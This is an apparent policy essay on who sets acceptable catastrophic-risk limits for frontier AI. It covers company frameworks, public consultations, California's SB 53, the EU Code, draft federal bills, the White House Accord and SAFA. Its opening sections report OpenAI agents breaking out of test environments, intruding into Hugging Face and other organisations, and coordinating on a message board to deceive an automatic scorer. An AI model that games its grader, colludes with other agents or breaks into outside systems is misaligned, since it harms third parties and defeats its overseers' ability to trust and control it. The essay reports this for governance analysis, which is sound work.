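| 17 July | Receives OpenAI's inquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19–20 July | | Gets an internal alert, then finds evidence against its own agents |
| 21 July | | Publicly accepts responsibility |
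| 29 July | Publishes its technical account | |
| 26 August | | Publishes its own report |

OpenAI thus took a week to learn what its agents had done. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, that the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

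Hugging Face was better placed than most victims would be. Its own security team detected and stopped the attack, and it published its findings four weeks before OpenAI did. OpenAI investigated jointly with Hugging Face and gave it access to models to improve its defences, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. But OpenAI gave this help voluntarily, and the framework has no procedure for an injured outsider to demand notice, compensation or a change in how OpenAI tests its models. If OpenAI had been less cooperative, Hugging Face would have had to rely on publicity and the courts.

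An organisation without a security team like Hugging Face's might learn of an intrusion only if OpenAI found it and disclosed it. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said that it would notify the owners. It said there were few such cases. Then, around the start of October, it disclosed that agents built on its platform had intruded on or harmed more than 100 organisations, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent. The July and October counts may cover different kinds of agent.

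Lawsuits are a slow remedy, as a case involving a different kind of harm shows. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account after its systems flagged it and staff reviewed it, but the company had not told the police. OpenAI maintains that her activity fell below its threshold for a referral, which it had also set alone. It has since said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. By November it faced 38 lawsuits, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado. One came from the provincial government, which had to sue to get the killer's chat logs.

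### Altman's remark about "some bad things"

In an interview Politico published on 4 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained where he disagreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he made an exception for "the really catastrophic risks". According to Dnews, he counted a serious loss of control over AI among them.

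Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* quotes Altman's reasons at greater length. He would not give up wide access for a promise of no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory in San Francisco should keep the technology and hand out its benefits.

Some criticism of Altman's remark ignores that he was not asking the world to accept mass deaths. But someone still has to decide when bad things become a catastrophe. A cyberattack that did $60 billion of damage would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it would count as catastrophic in the British government's risk register.

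His objection to concentrated control has merit. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself also makes a choice for everyone else, as critics of Anthropic pointed out over Mythos. Wide access lets users decide for themselves whether a tool is worth its risks, but it doesn't give that choice to a hospital that a stranger attacks with the tool's help.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that "[n]obody elected Altman to make that choice" and adds that money and politics push both executives and officials towards speed. In *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private*, Freese (2026) argues that owning a technology gives a company many rights, but should not give it the right to decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

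OpenAI's rules leave the final decision on residual risk to the chief executive or a deputy. This weakens the reply that nobody elects any chief executive and that Altman was giving an opinion in an interview. OpenAI doesn't claim that it should always decide alone, however. Dnews reports that the company has called for federal safety requirements, and that its lobbyists support a bill in the House of Representatives to place independent safety assessors inside leading AI companies.

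### Pausing, publishing and remaining the judge

OpenAI's conduct in August is its best reply to the critics. A day after concluding that Astra might be Critical, it told the public, and it accepted delays to its research while it tightened security. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the risks of advanced AI, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning. METR said that this set "an excellent precedent".

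In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. Forlini reports that an outside investigation by METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This matters for safety because agents that work together to hide their cheating are harder to supervise than agents that merely cheat.

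However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the run-up, which began in May and included the warnings OpenAI missed, and the week when it did not know its own agents were responsible. OpenAI covered those periods itself and admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

The investigators also had no say over Astra. OpenAI wrote the new safeguards, judged them sufficient and decided when to resume training. Outside testers could supply evidence, but the framework doesn't let anyone outside the company withhold approval. Machado similarly objects that OpenAI's pledge on police referrals gives no independent body the power to review individual decisions or impose penalties.

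None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra, and a regulator might have approved the same release. But OpenAI itself judged that the remaining risk was small enough, and it stood to earn money from the release. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it doesn't always put its commercial interest first, but the same rules would have allowed it to decide the other way.

OpenAI could have given outsiders time to object without a new regulator. It had already delayed Astra for several weeks. It could have published the system card two weeks before the release and shared details that might help attackers only with vetted testers. Outsiders would still have had no veto, but OpenAI would have had to answer their objections while it could still change its decision.

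## Public-input exercises run by AI companies

Nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have consulted the public on other matters since 2023. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google has commissioned a similar project.

The companies mostly asked people how a chatbot should behave. In the exercises in the table, no company asked people how likely or how large a catastrophe it may risk, and none put a draft safety framework out for public comment. Some company may have done so with less publicity, but Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy does not require it. In every case below, the company kept the final say.

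| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | At least 500 for each of ten teams | Rules for model behaviour | Prototypes and a new OpenAI team |
| Risk ranking with OpenAI, June 2023 | 1,000 Americans | What would make AI safe for the public | A written reply from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model |
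| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should advise and interact with people | Results for Meta to weigh alongside expert advice |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best | Some edits to OpenAI's behaviour rules |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How AI agents should act for users | No product change in Meta's account |

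### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides the outcome openly. It also stated that the results would not bind OpenAI, at least for the time being.

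OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour. It suggested some, such as whether an assistant should offer emotional support, and teams could also write their own. It chose this scope because it could test a recommendation by comparing two versions of a model. A company can't test a risk limit this way, since a catastrophe is too rare to show up in a trial. Being able to test recommendations is a sound reason to begin with behaviour, but OpenAI also wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and the grants did not provide that oversight.

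Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants for public input on AI, and ten won. The company's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike supported one winner's guidelines, even on vaccine information. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

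These findings would matter more for setting a risk limit than for deciding how a chatbot should behave. A company that consulted an online sample only once might record views that soon change, and it would probably overstate how much danger the wider public accepts. OpenAI responded by forming a team to build public input on model behaviour into its systems.

### How Anthropic turned votes into a constitution

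Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles the public had chosen. It already used a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to prefer those that fit better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology, replaced the company's list with one written by Americans.

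The researchers recruited a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275.

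To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants by how similarly they voted, which produced two groups. For each statement, it then estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Here is an invented example with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All 1,000 agree | Score |
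|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 62% | 87.2% | 0.98 × 0.62 = 0.61 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The cut-off in the real exercise was 0.723, so the second statement would enter the constitution and the first would not, although more people agreed with the first. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one that strongly disagrees.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, but it protects only the groups that the software detects. If 40 people scattered through group A all reject a statement, they barely change its score. The score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups at 86% each, the second statement would score 0.64 and fail.

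The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did this to make the comparison fair and to reduce the risk that training would fail, and they acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point. But the method meant that a public idea could be left out because Anthropic's list was short.

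The method excluded statements on which the groups disagreed, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty first. It is good at finding principles that nearly everyone already accepts, which makes it a poor way to set a risk limit. Any particular number would probably divide the participants and fall below the cut-off, leaving the company to choose one.

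About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests, and human raters saw little difference between them. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. These results are good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model worse, but weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution.

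Huang and colleagues told participants that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The resulting model was for research, however, and Huang and colleagues report no change to the Claude that customers used. They also screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without a filter had produced poor data. This filter is a reasonable shortcut for choosing a chatbot's principles, but in a consultation on catastrophic risk it would exclude people who have as much to lose as everyone else.

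One public principle does mention catastrophe. Under it, the model should prefer the response "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity". This helps the model choose between two answers but has no bearing on whether Anthropic should train or release a more dangerous model. Huang and colleagues write that they did not address public input into a company's governance decisions, and that their work could do harm if it distracted people from that question.

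### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave toward users. OpenAI shared a first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) so that people could understand and discuss its choices, and it later drew on the feedback. Critics would like OpenAI to do the same with its safety rules, but this exercise did not cover the Preparedness Framework, which governs which models OpenAI may release.

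In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a larger consultation on the Spec. About 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their rankings. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

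The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public accepts the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and used its own model to interpret the Spec. That model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have shifted its rankings towards what people like. Participants never read the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits, some written by a researcher and some by an AI system. Its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also expected public input to have less effect on its highest-ranking rules than on others. OpenAI published the data and acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps "may not offer enough legitimacy".

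OpenAI did not simply adopt the crowd's preferences, and its reason was fair. A person who ranks answers to one prompt can't see what happens when millions of people receive similar answers, such as large-scale political manipulation. This problem would be worse for catastrophic risk, where the harm does not appear in any single answer. People would need information and time to discuss the risk before they could give a useful opinion.

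### Deliberative forums with Meta and other firms

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The lab used this method for Meta in 2023 with people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

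One of the two sessions covered the principles that should guide how chatbots offer advice, and the other how they interact with people, according to the news site Democracy Technologies. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the results as a complement to the views the company collects from experts and other stakeholders. Meta's next forum on generative AI, in October 2024, covered how AI agents should offer personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

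Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring a forum on AI agents in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sponsor it. Outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials, and some of them answered participants' questions. If the 503 participants were split evenly between the two countries, the results for each country would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, precise enough to detect a large majority but not a narrow one.

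*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. So ordinary people can say which risks they would accept and on what conditions, at least when the subject is familiar. But a user who lets an agent handle her money bears the risk by choice and gets the benefit, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic could kill people who never used the product.

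The forum's effect on products is hard to find. Meta's account, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted but no changes Meta made in response. Cohere's chief AI officer welcomed the results because they confirmed the importance of areas the company already focused on. Stanford has announced a second industry forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

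### The exercise that came closest to risk

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what it would take to make AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond to them. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. Software then ranked all 136 statements by their wins and losses.

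*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports on an exercise designed to learn which risks its organisers should develop tests for. Participants cared more about who would be in control, and the categories on oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific type of risk. Worries about overbearing regulation ranked last. The organisers wrote 92 of the statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five.

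The ranking reveals little about people's views of catastrophic risk. The category for advanced AI, which included systems taking over, came sixth of 15. Biological weapons shared a category with scams and misinformation, so a high score there could reflect concern about any of them. More basically, ranking worries doesn't measure how much of any risk people would tolerate.

The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." This was defensible for an exercise meant to produce tests, but it meant that participants could not vote for the view that no level of risk from AI is acceptable.

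Six participants later met OpenAI staff. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that people's overreliance on AI needed better evaluation and pointed to its existing projects. It did not promise to change any release decision or safety rule.

### The case for consulting, and the agenda problem

These exercises show that companies can consult the public despite its size and limited knowledge. An organiser can recruit a representative sample of a thousand people in a few weeks, and OpenAI's ten grants cost $1 million in total. Deliberative forums also give participants information they would lack in an ordinary opinion poll.

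Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, proposes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical work. This matches the division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. His evidence that consultation rebuilds trust is weaker. He cites Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang says trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after reforms she helped lead. Other events in Taiwan during those years may also explain the rise, and a government that voters can remove may gain more trust by consulting than a company would.

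Rose concedes that many early projects were "easily siloed away from core governance". Critics can use this concession to support their main objection, that the company sets the agenda. It decides what to ask and when, pays for the exercise or chooses the partner who runs it, interprets the answers, and can ignore them. OpenAI itself listed "participation washing" among the dangers in its grant announcement, meaning consultation that makes a decision appear to have public consent without giving the public any influence.

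Independent organisers remove part of the problem. Stanford's outside reviewers make it harder for a sponsor to slant the briefing materials, and the Collective Intelligence Project published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But the sponsors still decide what to do with the results, and an unbiased discussion of how chatbots should give advice does not address catastrophic risk. Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The better exercises are partly representative and transparent, but none gave participants a way to hold the company to the outcome.

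Public agencies also consult without being bound by the results, so a non-binding consultation is not a sham in itself. The US nuclear regulator kept the final word after its workshops and comment period, as Chinese regulators do when they publish draft AI rules for comment. But the nuclear regulator invited comment on the safety goals themselves, and it had a mandate from Congress. A company can't get such a mandate by commissioning input from a sample of the public.

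A company could still ask the public the harder question of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. It could publish a draft risk threshold, let an independent body recruit the participants and write the briefing, and promise in advance to explain any departure from the participants' conclusions. Participants could consider, for example, what yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people they would accept in return for faster medical research, and whether their answer would change if a rival were about to release a similar model.

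Rose mentions a proposal for a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from public input to public oversight. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, is a partial precedent. Meta agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but did not promise to follow its advice on general policies, a category that would include a risk threshold.

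## Laws and accords that leave the risk limit to companies

A legislature can grant the public mandate that companies lack. Since 2025, California and the European Union have given legal force to company-written safety frameworks. The laws passed so far require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they wrote, but they do not state how much of that risk is acceptable. In 2026, the White House, members of Congress and the companies proposed further arrangements.

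### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially misleading claims about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

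The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

These figures determine which harms a framework must address. They specify severity but not likelihood, so they aren't a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. Otherwise, the framework describes the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" and the safeguards it applies. A developer that would release a model with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an incident and another that would stop at one in a million could both comply with SB 53 if each published its approach and followed it.

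The law stops a developer from quietly breaking its framework, but the developer may loosen the framework, as Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or similar harm. It set no numerical limit either, but courts would ultimately have decided what counted as unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year, it praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

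The Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection" was just as vague, but Congress gave a public agency the job of interpreting it, while California left that job to the regulated companies. California's approach has still spread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in state bills from New York to Michigan, and notes that a possible federal bill draws on them. Illinois goes further than California by requiring safety audits.

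### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they do this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups took part and could comment on several drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Outsiders still had far more chance to change the code than Anthropic or OpenAI gives them to change a safety framework.

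However, the experts left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to going ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. Under the Code, companies must make the criteria measurable, "describe and justify" them, and leave a safety margin. In practice, most criteria will be tiers of model capability, which companies already use as thresholds.

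A common numerical risk limit would have been hard to defend because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. The Code also gives a public body a way to object, which SB 53 largely lacks. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It can evaluate a model itself, and if it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

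The company therefore proposes a limit, and officials who think it too lax can contest it. It is hard to judge this early whether they will. The Code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's law-firm briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the result as a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law a day later. The blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

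Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That same month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts. The government could evidently stop a model when it chose to, so the conditions for doing so matter to developers as well as to the public.

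Anthropic's preferred conditions became known on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluation. To stop a model, the government would have to show several things:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
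- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This is overstated, because the bill's testing and disclosure duties would still apply to such a model. The bill's casualty threshold is also lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths.

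The word "imminent" is a bigger problem because the reported wording doesn't state what probability counts as imminent. The hypothetical model could cause 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times the draft's 50-person threshold, but the chance of that in any given year is only one in 1,000. A judge would have to decide whether that risk is imminent, and could easily refuse to block the model. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas in aviation and pharmaceuticals the company usually bears it.

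Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. CFO Dive reports that the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The department would not have to go to a judge first, but the risk would still have to be imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to report incidents within 72 hours. The post complains that the government would "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

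The two bills also differ on evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them, as long as payment didn't depend on the result, and would give an evaluator who found an imminent risk 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This risk is familiar wherever firms choose and pay their own inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would have congressional auditors report on this risk every year. Bullock still called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done.

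The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Four days after the leak, it told lawmakers the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode is good evidence for open drafting, since a few days of public criticism led Anthropic to agree to change a text it had been showing privately to the people it wanted to persuade.

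Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of 5 November, still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. On 30 November Amodei published a different legislative outline. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, federal rules would now set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied would remain liable for the harm they caused, so victims could still seek compensation.

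The new outline covers the training and internal use of models as well as their release. It would let the government block a model whose abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is closer to a public risk limit than anything in the October draft, but it is still a capability threshold, and the report doesn't mention who would set it.

Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a careful developer can do more if the law also binds its competitors. It also shows how much less a company asks of itself without such a law.

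### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, the president brokered an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and the heads of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment.
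2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes faults.
3. An independent external auditor assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

These measures could catch a developer whose controls fail, but they don't require it to accept less risk, because the signatories agreed on no limit that an auditor could measure a release against. The Accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

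As an elected president, Trump has some authority that companies lack, but he did not use it to set terms they could not refuse. He has described the arrangement as self-policing, and the signatories can leave without penalty.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies set dates for carrying out the Accord. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that day. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. More importantly, the Accord leaves the writing of those standards to the signatories, who promised to meet regularly to do it.

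### SAFA and the brokers' regulator

Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already begun to plan a permanent body, which they intend to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

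Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan failed, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly questioned new controls. Officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The companies went ahead "without government oversight" (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026).

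In late September the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how to carry out the companies' voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some of them think has too few resources. The table compares the plan with FINRA.

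| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1938 federal statute | An agreement among companies |
| Who can reject its rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency | No public body |
| Who must join | Nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public | Undecided, with Meta expected to be outside the first round |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
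| Appeals | To the SEC, then to federal courts | Not announced |

FINRA is funded by fees from its members, so it relies on industry money as SAFA would, but it gets its authority from the statute and from the SEC, which oversees it. FINRA files proposed rules with the SEC, which generally publishes them for comment and can reject them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private body may use government power without public supervision. SAFA would avoid that problem because it would have no government power, but for the same reason it could not compel a developer that stays out.

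Supervision also helps protect regulated firms from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court shielded stock exchanges' fixed commissions from antitrust law partly because the SEC oversaw them. AI companies that set standards together have no such protection. Crowell & Moring's October briefing reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A SAFA without a public supervisor could therefore face lawsuits for trying to restrain a reckless member, and could also be too weak to succeed.

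Even a faithful copy of FINRA would be poorly suited to catastrophic AI risk. FINRA mainly protects investors, who chose to deal with a broker and can often recover money from one. Victims of an AI catastrophe would not have chosen to deal with the company that caused it and would be unlikely to recover money from it.

### Does law turn a company's limit into a public one?

The best argument for these arrangements is that a numerical risk limit fixed in statute today might rest on a bad estimate, so the law instead makes each company publish its framework, forbids misleading statements about it and penalises departures from it. Legislators can tighten the law as the science improves, and voters can replace them if the results disappoint.

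Publication also helps agencies enforce existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. Such an agency has a much easier case against a developer that secretly breaks a published safety promise than against one that never promised anything.

These are real gains in accountability, but they cover only whether a company keeps the limit it set. If OpenAI followed its framework and accepted a risk that most people would reject, SB 53 would give California no grounds to object. Uncertainty about the numbers is a reason to set them provisionally, as the American nuclear regulator did with its two-year trial. The regulator didn't let each utility choose its own goal during the trial.

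Critics think the problem begins with who writes the rules. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, argued in a 2023 *New York Times* essay that policy choices had helped today's large technology companies become so dominant, and that AI could entrench them further. By that reasoning, leaving risk limits to developers is also a policy choice, and it benefits those developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him asking "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

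Gomez also has a stake, because strict standards could cost Cohere more than its larger rivals, and its framework scored lowest in the SaferAI study. His question is still fair. The trade commission's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also warns against companies using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Zuckerberg's answer, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), is that each company should be responsible for its own products. That approach avoids a cartel but leaves every developer to judge its own risks.

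The history of these rules strengthens the critics' case. Companies wrote safety frameworks, and states then required such frameworks by law. Anthropic's draft bill borrowed California's thresholds, and OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress codify the state laws. Supporters of each proposal can cite the one before it, although no legislature debated what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Lawmakers did choose the figure of 50 casualties themselves, but what companies had found practical to promise shaped most of what the laws require.

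Trahan restated her objection more simply after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems: "We can't run AI safety on the honor system". Others in Congress reject the idea of an acceptable level of risk. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasts their approach with the outline from Amodei, who considers a pause or ban "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but a legislature has a better claim than a chief executive to settle that disagreement.

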